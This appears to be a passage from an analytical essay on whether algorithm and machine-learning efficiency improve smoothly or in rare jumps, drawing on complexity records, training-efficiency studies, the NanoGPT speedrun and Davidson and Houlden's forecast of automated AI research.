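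Progress on matrix multiplication, by contrast, slowed steadily. Between 1990 and the mid-2020s, researchers lowered the exponent from 2.376 to just under 2.372. A curve fitted to that record would have put the limit close to 2.37. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI lowered the exponent to 2.25. On November 24 it proved that no lower exponent is possible, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026). The matching proof came seven weeks after the algorithm, compared with about a decade for matrix chains. Aaronson recalls that colleagues had often been extremely confident that the true exponent was 2, which was too optimistic, whereas experts had been too pessimistic about 3SUM.

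On the same day in October, OpenAI also improved on n log n for multiplying two n-digit numbers. Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks such records, gives the exponent of the logarithm as 1 minus about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵⁵. Liu lists a 1969 lower bound of n log n, but only for a restricted version of the problem in which the algorithm must produce each digit of the answer before reading more of the input.

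The size of these advances varies enormously, even without constant factors:

| Problem | Earlier steps | New steps | Speedup at size 1 million, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum flow, m links | About m^1.5 | m^(1 + o(1)) | Up to about 1,000-fold |
| Matrix multiplication, n rows | n^2.372 | About n^2.25 | About 5-fold |
| Single-source shortest paths, sparse network | n log n | n (log n)^(2/3) | 2.7-fold |
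| 3SUM | n² | n^1.9992 | 1.1% |
| All-pairs shortest paths | n³ | n^2.9995 | 0.7% |
| Multiplying two numbers | n log n | Slightly less | Too small to measure |

A network would need about 2^2000 points before the new all-pairs algorithm was, in theory, twice as fast as a cubic one. At any realistic size it would be much slower, because its constant factors are enormous. Rome and colleagues sort running times into eight broad classes and often round up, so n^2.9995 would probably still count as cubic. The end of a plateau can therefore matter a great deal to theorists, who now know that n³ was not the limit, without helping anyone find a route faster.

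### A base rate for broken plateaus

Liu's figures give a rough estimate that at most about a fifth of open algorithm families, meaning those without a matching lower bound, improve in a decade. About eight of the 113 families (7%) improved in the 2010s, and about 41 were still open in 2021. Dividing eight by 41 gives 20% a decade, or about 2% a year. At that rate, half of all open plateaus would last more than 30 years.

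The figure is a maximum because some of the eight families may have become optimal when they improved, or by 2021, and these also belong in the denominator because they were open when the decade began. The figure also assumes that the 22 exponential families are closed. If they count as open because they could improve to a smaller exponential, the rate falls to 13%.

The rate could be higher, though, for the families that can still improve. Suppose that half of the 41 are already at an unproved ceiling. The other half then produced all eight improvements, a rate of 39% per decade. Under this assumption, a family with no matching bound starts with a 50% chance of being at its ceiling. The chance rises to 73% after 20 years without progress, 88% after 40 and 95% after 60. All-pairs shortest paths had spent more than 60 years at an exponent of 3 when it improved. The calculation allows for such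 cases, since one in twenty plateaus of that length should still end in an improvement, but the example shows how much these estimates depend on the next decade resembling the 2010s.

That assumption already looks doubtful. All-pairs shortest paths, matrix multiplication and integer multiplication are in Liu's survey, and all three improved in October 2026. At the rate of the 2010s, one of the 113 families would improve every 15 months on average, so three in a month is 45 times that rate. One month is a short and unusual sample, and two of the three gains were tiny. But the old rate reflects what human researchers found with the time they had, and AI systems can now make many more attempts.

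The calculation also wrongly treats families as independent. Researchers had linked dozens of problems by showing that a faster algorithm for one would give a faster algorithm for the others. They used these links mainly as evidence that the problems were hard, but the links also mean that problems can stay on a plateau for decades and then improve together. The algorithm behind the 3SUM result led to faster algorithms for many other problems, including a version of the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable items within a weight limit.

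Some links between problems run in only one direction. An algorithm that finds three points on a line in a plane can also solve 3SUM, but a faster 3SUM algorithm doesn't help to find the points. According to Alman and Vassilevska Williams, the new result doesn't speed up the search for such points, but it removes the main reason to think that no speedup exists. A forecaster should move the point-finding problem from "probably finished" to "unknown".

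### What a matching bound leaves open

Even a proven limit on speed applies only to the problem as stated. If two strings of length n differ by at most k edits, known algorithms can find their edit distance in about n + k² steps. For strings of a million letters with up to a thousand differences, that is about 2 million steps instead of a trillion. This is consistent with the quadratic lower bound, which applies to the worst case, where the strings differ a lot.

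It also leaves room for approximate answers. According to *Edit Distance Approximation*, for years the best algorithms running in clearly fewer than n² steps could only guarantee an answer at most about three times too large. In October 2026 OpenAI found a method that gets within any chosen percentage of the true distance in almost linear time. The exact problem stayed on its plateau, but answers good enough for many users became much faster to compute, at least in theory.

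Smaller gains on the exact problem remain possible too. The bound rules out an n^1.9 algorithm but not an n²/(log n)² one, as Zhou notes. At n = 1 million, the latter would be 400 times faster than n², ignoring constant factors. That is far more than the 0.7% gain from the new exponent for all-pairs shortest paths.

For families without a matching bound, it is also difficult to tell a hard problem from a neglected one. More than half of Liu's families have only a trivial lower bound, sometimes because it already matches the best algorithm and sometimes because few people have worked on a better bound. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) argues that the fall of ETH and SETH makes bounds without assumptions more important, but they are hard to prove. Every lower bound in Liu's survey that dates from after the 2000s is conditional. Without a proof, the number of serious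 attempts is better evidence of a ceiling than the length of the plateau.

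## Which pattern machine learning efficiency has followed

No one has proven a limit on how efficient language models can become, so the evidence has to come from the record of past models. Some researchers see smooth exponential improvement in that record, while others see one or two large jumps whose benefits kept growing for years afterwards.

### The smooth trend

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and colleagues compared hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, making models about 22,000 times more efficient in total.

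The estimate of a halving every eight months rests partly on an assumption that progress was steady. Ho and colleagues fitted an equation in which efficiency grows exponentially with time and all laboratories have equally good methods at any moment. Such an equation would give a growth rate even if all the progress had come in two jumps.

In a 2026 essay for the research group Epoch AI, Ho calls the assumption about laboratories clearly false. Ho also takes seriously an objection by the researcher Parker Whitfill, who argues that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower. The error bars on the published estimates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. This guess includes the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into a useful assistant.

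DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at tenfold a year it would be about a million times more efficient. A gain that large is hard to reconcile with their fairly similar designs. To explain it, Ho suggests that a few methods may have an advantage that grows with the amount of computation, and that much of the progress may have come from better data.

### Small gains from single improvements

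Gundlach and colleagues looked for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They took a small modern language model, put back one older component at a time, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. The model was a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Transformers, introduced in 2017, relate each word directly to other words in the text and are the basis of most current language models.

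| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each attention step instead of after it | 1.87 |
| A newer optimizer (AdamW instead of plain gradient descent) | 1.67 |
| A newer way to encode word positions (rotary instead of sinusoidal) | 1.44 |
| A newer activation function (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17 |
| A simpler rescaling formula (RMSNorm instead of layer normalization) | 1.09 |
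| Different schedules for the size of training steps | Under 1.05 |

None of these changes doubled efficiency, and together they achieved less than their separate gains suggest. Multiplying the gains since pre-Transformer designs predicts a 21.7-fold improvement, but Gundlach and colleagues measured only 7.9-fold. For four changes made after 2017, the predicted gain was 3.55-fold and the measured gain 1.33-fold. The researchers compare the problem to testing a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would perform worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved. Combining the gains reported in separate papers probably exaggerates progress in the same way.

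Gundlach and colleagues then added estimates from the literature for improvements they could not easily test: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each piece of text, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into units. That brings the total to a factor of about 76, and the estimate from historical models is 290 times larger than that.

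### Gains that grow with computation

A compute-equivalent gain is usually a single number. Gundlach and colleagues make it a function of computation, f(C), where the new method using computation C/f(C) matches the old method using C. If f(C) rises with C, the method is a scale-dependent innovation, and a test on small models will understate its value to a company that trains large ones.

To look for such innovations, they trained Transformers and LSTMs of many sizes. An LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design before the Transformer, reads a text in order and carries forward a summary of what it has read. They fitted the results for each design with a power law:

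L − L₀ = A·C^(−α)

Here L is the loss and L₀, which they set at 1.9, is the loss that would remain even with unlimited computation, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The constant A fixes the starting level, and α is how quickly the loss above L₀ falls as computation grows. They found an α of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern Transformers, so doubling the computation removes 4.5% of an LSTM's loss above L₀ and 6.2% of a Transformer's.

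That small difference adds up over many doublings. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching a remaining loss of 3.4, and 29 times at 2.5. Extending the fits to the training budgets of 2017 gives a gain of about 77 times. Neither the components introduced after 2017 nor a change of optimizer had much effect on α, which was 0.089 for a Transformer with older parts.

The other scale-dependent change was a new rule for dividing training computation between model size and the amount of training text. In 2020 a team led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most additional computation into larger models, with model size growing as C^0.73 and training text as C^0.27, where C is total computation. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that the two should grow about equally. The rules perform similarly at the scales Kaplan's team tested, which helps explain why the mistake persisted,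 but the newer rule's advantage grows with scale. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, it is 3.7 times as efficient at 1.3 × 10²² operations, typical of a notable model in 2023, and more than 40 times as efficient at 10²⁵.

At the 2023 budget, the gains multiply as follows:

- The change from LSTMs to Transformers that follow the 2020 spending rule gives a factor of 352, or 72% of the total on a logarithmic scale.
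- The 2022 spending rule gives a factor of 3.7, or 16%.
- All the scale-invariant changes together give a factor of 2.6, or 12%.

The product is about 3,360, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of its logarithm. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress was less steady than the exponential trend suggests, with long periods of refinement between rare design changes. The Transformer resembles an improvement in a textbook algorithm's time complexity because its advantage grows with the size of the job, while the other improvements resemble better constant factors.

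### How one jump can look like steady progress

Even if most of the gain came from two changes, the history can look smooth rather than stepped because the training budgets of notable models grew steadily, by about 4.1 times a year. To match a Transformer trained with computation C, an LSTM needs computation proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows roughly as C^0.39, or as C^0.33 with the older components.

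Gundlach and colleagues report that the advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, which corresponds to growth in proportion to the training budget raised to a power of about 0.35. The table applies that rate to a laboratory that adopts a mixture-of-experts Transformer, invents nothing itself, and multiplies its training budget by 4.1 each year.

| Years since adoption | Computation per model | Gain over an LSTM, relative to year 0 | Gain over a dense Transformer |
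|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 17 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 4 | 283 | 7.1 | 2 |
| 6 | 4,750 | 19 | 2 |

The laboratory's efficiency doubles about every 17 months when measured against an LSTM, which makes a straight line on a logarithmic chart. It hasn't improved since year 0 when measured against a dense Transformer, a model that uses all its parameters for every piece of text. Both columns are correct, but only the last shows that the laboratory has stopped finding better methods.

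The step at adoption can also be hard to see. If a laboratory switches while its models are small, the initial gain may be modest, and most of the benefit then appears as a gradual trend over the following years.

The growing advantage over an LSTM also has little practical meaning by the end of the table, because nobody would train an LSTM at that scale. Comparing every method with the same old algorithm measures how inefficient that algorithm would be today. To count new discoveries, it is better to compare each method with its immediate predecessor.

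Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that companies measure progress every few months. In one of Davidson's invented examples, a method gives a 1.1-fold gain at 10²⁰ operations and a 4-fold gain at 10²⁵. A company that measured the gain only once, when it adopted the method at the smaller scale, would record 10% progress. A historian who compared the company's later, larger models with the method it had discarded would record 300%.

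Even among current models, the measured efficiency gain depends on the reference model and the test. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) compares the AI company's training recipe with those of four openly available models. Measured by how well the models predict mathematical reasoning, the recipe is 127 times as efficient as DeepSeek V4 Pro's and 15 times as efficient as Nemotron 3 Ultra's, a more than eightfold difference. On private computer code, the two gains are almost the same, at 48 and 47 times.

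### How far to trust the reconstruction

The experiments are much smaller than the models they are meant to explain. Ho points out that the LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, so the 2023 figures lie five to six orders of magnitude beyond most of the measurements. A power law that holds for small models may not hold for larger ones.

Even if the power law holds, the total depends heavily on the difference between the two values of α. Gundlach and colleagues changed that difference by 25% in either direction while holding fixed the loss measured at 10¹⁶ operations, and the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. With no measured point held fixed, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, but this is a harsher test because the altered curves no longer fit the experiments. They found that the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the progress in every case. Their earlier version put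 the total at 6,930, about twice the later figure, but the share from scale-dependent changes was again close to 90%.

The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and published little about scaling LSTMs. Better settings might give LSTMs a higher α. Settings can matter a lot. When the team turned off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, a small LSTM's loss fell from 6.5 to 5.9. Other researchers found settings that removed most of plain gradient descent's supposed weakness in training Transformers.

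The reconstructed gain of 3,360-fold is smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate by a factor of 6.5. Over 11 years that is a small difference, since the two totals correspond to growth of about 2.1 and 2.5 times a year. But the agreement is weak confirmation, because both totals could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The result at small scale is stronger because it needs no extrapolation. At 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of well-known improvements to the training method adds up to perhaps only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give in ten years.

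The study also leaves out much of what changed, because it includes no experiments on data and stops in 2023, before developers used reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) to teach models to reason through problems at length. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this shift improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining computation would, although the resulting models cost more to run.

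### Better data

Ho leans towards better data as the larger cause of progress. Early language models learned from loosely filtered web pages, while recent ones learn from text that developers have cleaned, selected or generated to teach particular skills. Ho cites DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate the larger BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% of BERT's training computation, though someone had to train BERT first. Models also improved over the year before Ho's essay without much growth in training computation, which scale-dependent methods can't easily explain.

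Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models with different combinations of the two. At 10¹⁹ operations, newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and newer recipes 3.7-fold, or about 51% and 24% a year. The two gains were nearly independent, so a better dataset helped old and new recipes about equally.

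Patel and Han's test starts two years after the Transformer appeared, so it leaves out the largest jump in Gundlach and colleagues' account. It also scores models on ten sets of questions, whereas Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on a fixed kind of text. Training on educational pages can greatly improve a model's answers to school questions while hardly improving its predictions of ordinary web pages. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach credits the researcher Steven Byrnes with pointing out that the two kinds of measure could give quite different values for data quality. Gundlach accepts that data may explain most of the progress on specialized tests, such as advanced mathematics.

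For general training, though, Gundlach thinks how developers used their data mattered more than its quality. OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same text about ten times. A later replication of the smallest GPT-2 matched its score on a test of common sense with about a tenth as much training text, but it also avoided most of this repetition. Gundlach guesses that better data quality, with the amount of data held fixed, contributed only a factor of 2 to 4.

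Patel and Han doubt that their result applies fully to the largest models. A small model has little capacity, so poor text crowds out useful text, while a large one can absorb both. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so developers have to repeat it. They add that new model designs may have been valuable mainly for making very large training runs possible, which a test at 10¹⁹ operations can't measure.

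Data could have produced either pattern. Developers moved from pages that Reddit users had linked to, which gave about nine billion words and word fragments, to filtered copies of the whole web, and that move could count as one jump. Years of improvements to the filters would look like smooth progress. Developers can improve a fixed stock of human writing only so far, so Patel and Han see a possible ceiling. They have not tested how well computer-generated text can extend that stock.

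### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a small competition, provides much denser data on training efficiency. Contributors try to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The text and the target loss of 3.28 are fixed. Each record comes with its code and training time, so the records can be tested in nearly the same way as the textbook catalog.

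Contributors set 82 records between May 2024 and April 2026, cutting the training time from about 45 minutes to less than a minute and a half, a 33-fold gain. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an analysis of these records in July 2026. The first 18 records brought the time down to roughly three minutes by January 2025, a 14-fold gain in eight months, mostly with techniques that others had already developed. Progress slowed sharply when fewer such techniques were left to borrow, and the next 64 records brought only a 2.3-fold gain over the following fifteen months.

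After that slowdown, the gains stayed steady. None of the later records cut the time by more than 8%, and the average cut was about 1.3%. The largest therefore contributed at most about a tenth of the period's progress on a logarithmic scale. Textbook families with one or two enormous improvements show nearly the opposite pattern.

METR also estimated what the later gains cost. It interviewed two leading contributors, who had spent about 140 hours on six records that together cut the time by 9.8%. For all the other records, it used an AI model to estimate the effort from their code and discussions, then raised those estimates by 58% to match what the contributors had reported. By this estimate, each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. The figure for before January 2025 was about $200, because it left out the work of inventing the borrowed techniques.

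The price did not rise noticeably while the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. METR compares this with a standard equation for research progress:

growth rate of A = R·A^(−β)

A is efficiency, R is research effort and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β were 1, doubling efficiency would double the effort needed for the next 1% improvement. Steady effort per 1% improvement means that β is near zero. METR calls this stability surprising and doubts that it would last over a wider range. The estimates of working time are also rough, since contributors spend many hours on failed ideas and informal discussion.

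Contributors to the speedrun build on the current best program, which has many parts to adjust, and each change can make others possible. Independent random draws from a fixed pool of ideas could not have produced this series of records, because by the 1/n rule, 64 more records would require more than 10²⁷ times as many attempts. The speedrun looks more like a mixed-integer programming solver than a single textbook algorithm. So far, its later gains have not become smaller or harder to achieve, which fits neither gradual slowing nor rare jumps.

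Gundlach finds that from 2019 to 2026, improvements of this kind cut the operations needed by a factor of about 1.6 a year, or 30 in total, with data and model size fixed. That is more than the ablation experiments suggest. For 2019–2023, Gundlach and colleagues' method gives a 2.85-fold gain at this scale, while the speedrun's rate implies 6.77-fold. Some of the excess may be tuning that works only for this competition, and the rest could be small innovations that the experiments missed. Adding the whole difference to the reconstruction would still lower the share of the two scale-dependent changes only from 88% to about 80%.

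We can't tell from the competition whether another large jump is coming. Its rules fix the size of the model, so a method that helps only in much larger models would not set a record. Gundlach finds no record that is clearly of the strongly scale-dependent kind, and gains were slightly larger on smaller models. The speedrun is good evidence that small improvements can continue for a long time, but large training runs may also depend on rarer design changes.

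### The sharp fall in OpenAI's loss

Until late 2026, outsiders knew little about the efficiency of the most advanced models. Then OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss, which is the loss after a model has learned to predict text but before reinforcement learning. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that this loss is central to understanding progress in AI. OpenAI had measured it for its models since GPT-3.5 on its own unpublished code, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

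The period covered by the slow first line includes a plateau. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. That drop of 0.08, between models released months apart, is as large as the total drop on the fitted line over the three years to February 2026. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and large gains from GPT-5.3 onwards. A model with a loss of about 0.76 has since produced groundbreaking results in mathematics.

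A drop, a long plateau and another drop look like progress in steps, not smooth deceleration. With an α of 0.093 and budgets that grow 4.1 times a year, the reducible part of the loss would shrink by about 12% a year, so each year's fall would be a little smaller than the last.

However, a company can also lower loss by spending more on computation, so a lower loss does not necessarily mean more efficient training. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, had already reached about the same loss as the later GPT-5.5. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition. On this account, research may have progressed steadily, and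 the step came from the timing of a large training run. Commercial products can improve in steps for the same reason.

Converting the fall into a compute-equivalent gain would require knowing how much computation each model used and the lowest loss possible on OpenAI's code. The result depends heavily on that lowest loss. If α is 0.093, going from 0.91 to 0.76 is equivalent to about 21 times as much computation with a lowest possible loss of 0.3, and about 134 times as much with one of 0.5. Even this range is only an illustration, because Gundlach and colleagues measured that α on small models of web text.

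The measurements could also distort the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's test set is small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artifact. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models split text into units, and it is unclear whether the figures correct for this. Longer units are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could hide some progress during the plateau, but it would not explain a steep fall two years later.

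A second company's record could help show whether the break was specific to OpenAI. Anthropic's loss curve, published in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), also falls over time. Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of training budgets and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses that pretraining loss doesn't depend on later reinforcement learning.

That limitation matters for the plateau because OpenAI's models improved greatly between 2023 and late 2025, and Mowshowitz attributes almost all of that progress to later training and the shift to reasoning models. Broad indexes of capability, which combine the effects of both stages, show no break in 2026 like the one in the loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR researchers that models differ in how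 well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. If so, gains in reasoning could keep overall capability rising smoothly while pretraining stalls and then jumps.

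## Forecasting machine learning efficiency under each pattern

The record of training efficiency contains both long runs of small gains and a few very large ones, so a forecaster has to choose a pattern or give some weight to each. Two forecasts with the same average rate of progress can differ by a factor of ten after five years, depending on which pattern they assume. The histories of sorting and shortest paths could help a forecaster choose, but only if training a language model is similar enough to those problems.

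### Are mature algorithms a fair comparison?

Sorting is the same problem today as in 1945, but the aims of machine learning keep changing. Developers first wanted models that predicted text well, then models that answered test questions, and now they want agents that can finish long tasks. A method may help a lot with one of these and very little with another. In a catalog of algorithms, each new aim would start a new family, and some families make most of their progress soon after they begin. Changing aims could therefore keep progress going in a way that a fixed problem can't.

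Machine learning efficiency also has no proven limit, so nobody can show that the jumps are running out. The catalogs therefore give some reason to expect rare jumps, but no reason to think that few remain.

The third difference is that machine learning research needs chips and data. A computer scientist can show on paper that mergesort beats bubble sort on long lists, but developers have to train models on suitable text to find out whether a method works. A shortage of chips or data could therefore cause a plateau in machine learning even if researchers had plenty of good ideas.

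However, machine learning and algorithm research both look for procedures that get the same result with less computation. The Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM, for example, resembles an improvement in time complexity. Forecasters already use evidence from both fields. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) drew on several areas of machine learning and computer science to estimate how fast AI software improves. A machine learning problem can also be kept constant, as in the NanoGPT speedrun, whose rules make training almost as well defined as sorting.

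The speedrun's later progress, though, looked more like that of a mixed-integer programming solver. Perhaps a whole training recipe improves like a solver, which has many parts, while a single central part, such as the model's basic design, improves like a textbook algorithm family. A realistic forecast may need to account for both kinds of progress.

### A smooth forecast with a ceiling

Eth and Davidson consider what would happen if AI systems took over all AI research while the amount of computer hardware stayed fixed. Better software would make the AI researchers more productive, and they would then improve the software further. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, adds a ceiling to this loop and simulates how far it would go. (Forethought is a research organisation.)

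The simulation starts from a standard equation for research progress. S is the level of software, L is research labour and C is the computation available for experiments. Leaving out some constants:

dS/dt = a·R^λ·S^(1 − β), where R = L^α·C^(1 − α)

The exponent λ is below 1 because researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. With a higher β, the difficulty of finding improvements rises faster. The exponent α is the importance of labour relative to experiments. AI does the research, so L grows in proportion to S, while C is constant. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(λα − β).

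Davidson and Houlden rewrite this with two quantities that are easier to estimate. The first, p = λα, measures how strongly the pace of progress responds to more parallel labour. The second is the returns to research effort, r = λα/β, which is how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling time follows from the one before:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

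Each doubling is faster than the last if r is above 1 and slower if r is below 1. With r fixed above 1, software would become infinitely good in a finite time. To prevent this, Davidson and Houlden subtract the same amount from r after every doubling, so that r reaches zero at the ceiling.

### Where the inputs come from

The median estimate of r is 1.2, within a range of 0.4 to 3.6. It comes from a single measurement and a series of adjustments. In computer vision, training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden then make these changes:

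- They double the figure to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable AI researchers.
- They raise it to 4 for improvements made after pretraining.
- They lower it to 3 because computation for experiments would no longer grow.
- They lower it to 1.7 because past researchers could pick the easy ideas at each new scale of hardware, which would stop if hardware were fixed.
- They subtract 0.5 because software will be closer to its ceiling by 2030.

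Changing one of these steps can change whether the forecast shows progress accelerating. For the first adjustment, Davidson and Houlden chose a factor of 2, between the 1.7 suggested by small machine learning experiments and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity. If the later steps stay the same, a factor of 1.7 gives an r of about 1.0, at which progress does not accelerate, while 2.5 gives about 1.5. The later NanoGPT records, which did not become more expensive as training got faster, would suggest a much higher r, but they cover only one doubling of speed.

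The distance to the ceiling is even less certain. Davidson and Houlden suppose that the first AI able to automate AI research takes 10²⁸ operations to train. A human brain performs perhaps 10²⁴ in a lifetime of learning, so training could become about four orders of magnitude more efficient before it matched human learning. They widen this estimate to between two and six orders of magnitude.

Davidson and Houlden then add four to ten orders of magnitude for the ways human learning falls short of the best possible. A brain has around 10¹⁴ connections but takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of data in 30 years, far fewer than developers would use for a network of that size. People also spend much of their time learning things unrelated to AI research. Multiplying all the high estimates gives 14 orders of magnitude, which they cut to ten because the total seemed extreme and some gains may overlap.

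The resulting estimate is 6–16 orders of magnitude, and Davidson and Houlden say it involves a fair amount of guesswork. The largest past gain in training efficiency they cite is two orders of magnitude. Fitting a logistic curve to past data could not narrow this range reliably either, because such fits estimate a distant upper limit very poorly.

The last important input is how much faster software would improve as soon as AI took over the research. Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They estimate that software would improve 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. The gain is much smaller than the 900-fold increase in labour because the AI systems would duplicate work and have limited computation for experiments.

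### What the smooth forecast predicts

Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn at random from these ranges. In 57% of runs, at least three years of AI progress at the recent rate happened within one year, and in 18% at least ten years did. They attribute half of recent progress to growing computation, so three years of AI progress here means six years of software progress. Allowing for the time needed to retrain models hardly changed the results. When they let AI speed up research gradually before fully taking it over, the chance of at least ten years of progress in one year rose from about 18% to 32%.

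An example with median values shows how the ceiling works. Suppose 36 doublings are left (about 11 orders of magnitude) and p is 0.3. Each doubling lowers r by 1.2/36, or about 0.033. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software has recently doubled every three months, so with an eightfold speedup the first doubling takes about 11 days.

| Doublings completed | r | Time needed for the next doubling | Time since the start |
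|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 11 days | 0 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 10 days | 2 months |
| 12 | 0.8 | 11 days | 4 months |
| 18 | 0.6 | 19 days | 7 months |
| 24 | 0.4 | 2 months | 13 months |
| 30 | 0.2 | 2.9 years | 4.6 years |

After six doublings, r falls to 1, and it stays below 1 for the remaining five sixths of the distance to the ceiling. Progress peaks at only 14% above its starting speed, so nearly all the acceleration comes from the initial eightfold speedup and very little from the feedback loop. The slowdown is visible long before the ceiling, since the first 24 doublings take about 13 months and the next six take three and a half years.

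Eleven orders of magnitude are about 36 doublings of training efficiency, but the simulation counts doublings of software, where a doubling is any improvement as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software in this sense doubles every three months and training efficiency every six, so eleven orders of magnitude of training efficiency would be about 73 doublings of software.

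They also describe this distance as 11 years of AI progress at the recent rate. If software supplies half of that progress, covering the distance with software alone would take 22 years of software progress, or 88 doublings.

In each version, r reaches 1 after a sixth of the distance, which is about 12 doublings out of 73 or 15 out of 88. But the amount of progress in the first year depends on how many doublings are left. With 36 left, the first year brings about 23 doublings, equal to 2.9 years of recent AI progress. With 88 left, it brings about 35, equal to 4.4 years. The three-year mark in the headline finding falls between these two results.

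How r falls matters even more. Davidson and Houlden warn that it could drop early, if further gains require experiments that need more computation than anyone has, or stay near its current value until software is within a factor of ten of the ceiling. If r stayed at 1.2, the first 33 of 36 doublings would take less than eight months. If it fell by equal amounts instead, those 33 doublings would take about 33 years.

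All these versions assume smooth progress. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that they assume smooth trends and leave out the possibility that very capable AI finds a radically new approach, or that the current approach stops producing gains soon after AI takes over the research. They conclude that their simulation understates the chance of extreme results in both directions. Eth and Davidson similarly treat some quantities as continuous that would really grow in small steps. This does little harm if the steps are small, but it could badly distort the forecast if most progress comes from a few very large ones.

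### A forecast with jumps

Suppose that many small improvements together multiply training efficiency by 1.5 every year, and that about once a decade, at a random time, a new method multiplies it by 100. The small improvements add 0.18 orders of magnitude a year and the jumps add 0.2 on average, for a total of 0.38, which is equivalent to smooth growth by a factor of 2.4 a year. These numbers are illustrative, but they are not far from the record, which includes growth by a factor of 1.6 a year in the speedrun and an estimated 77-fold to 91-fold gain from the Transformer at 2017 training budgets.

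If jumps arrive independently at an average rate of h per year, the chance of exactly k jumps in t years is

e^(−ht)·(ht)ᵏ / k!

Over five years, ht is 0.5, which gives these results:

| Jumps in five years | Probability | Total gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 7.6 times |
| 1 | 30% | 760 times |
| 2 | 8% | 76,000 times |
| 3 or more | 1% | At least 7.6 million times |

The smooth forecast for the same period is a gain of about 76-fold, which the stepped forecast never produces. If progress comes in jumps, a company that plans for a 76-fold gain will probably overestimate the actual gain by a factor of ten, and will otherwise underestimate it by at least a factor of ten.

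The jumps partly average out over longer periods. The standard deviation of the stepped forecast, measured in orders of magnitude, is 75% of the expected progress over five years and 38% over twenty. There is still a 14% chance of no jump in twenty years.

This calculation assumes that there is always another jump to find. Under step-like exhaustion, there may be none left. A forecaster who gives this a 50% chance should raise the probability of only a 7.6-fold gain from 61% to 80%. Five years without a jump would be weak evidence of exhaustion, raising its probability from 50% to 62%.

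A jump may also speed up the progress that follows it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares how well several curves fit four measures of AI capability. On three of them, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast. Training efficiency, which these measures don't track, could follow the same pattern. If a 100-fold jump at the start of the five years also doubled the pace of small improvements, from 1.5-fold to 2.25-fold a year, the total gain would be about 5,800-fold instead of 760-fold.

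### Counting effort instead of years

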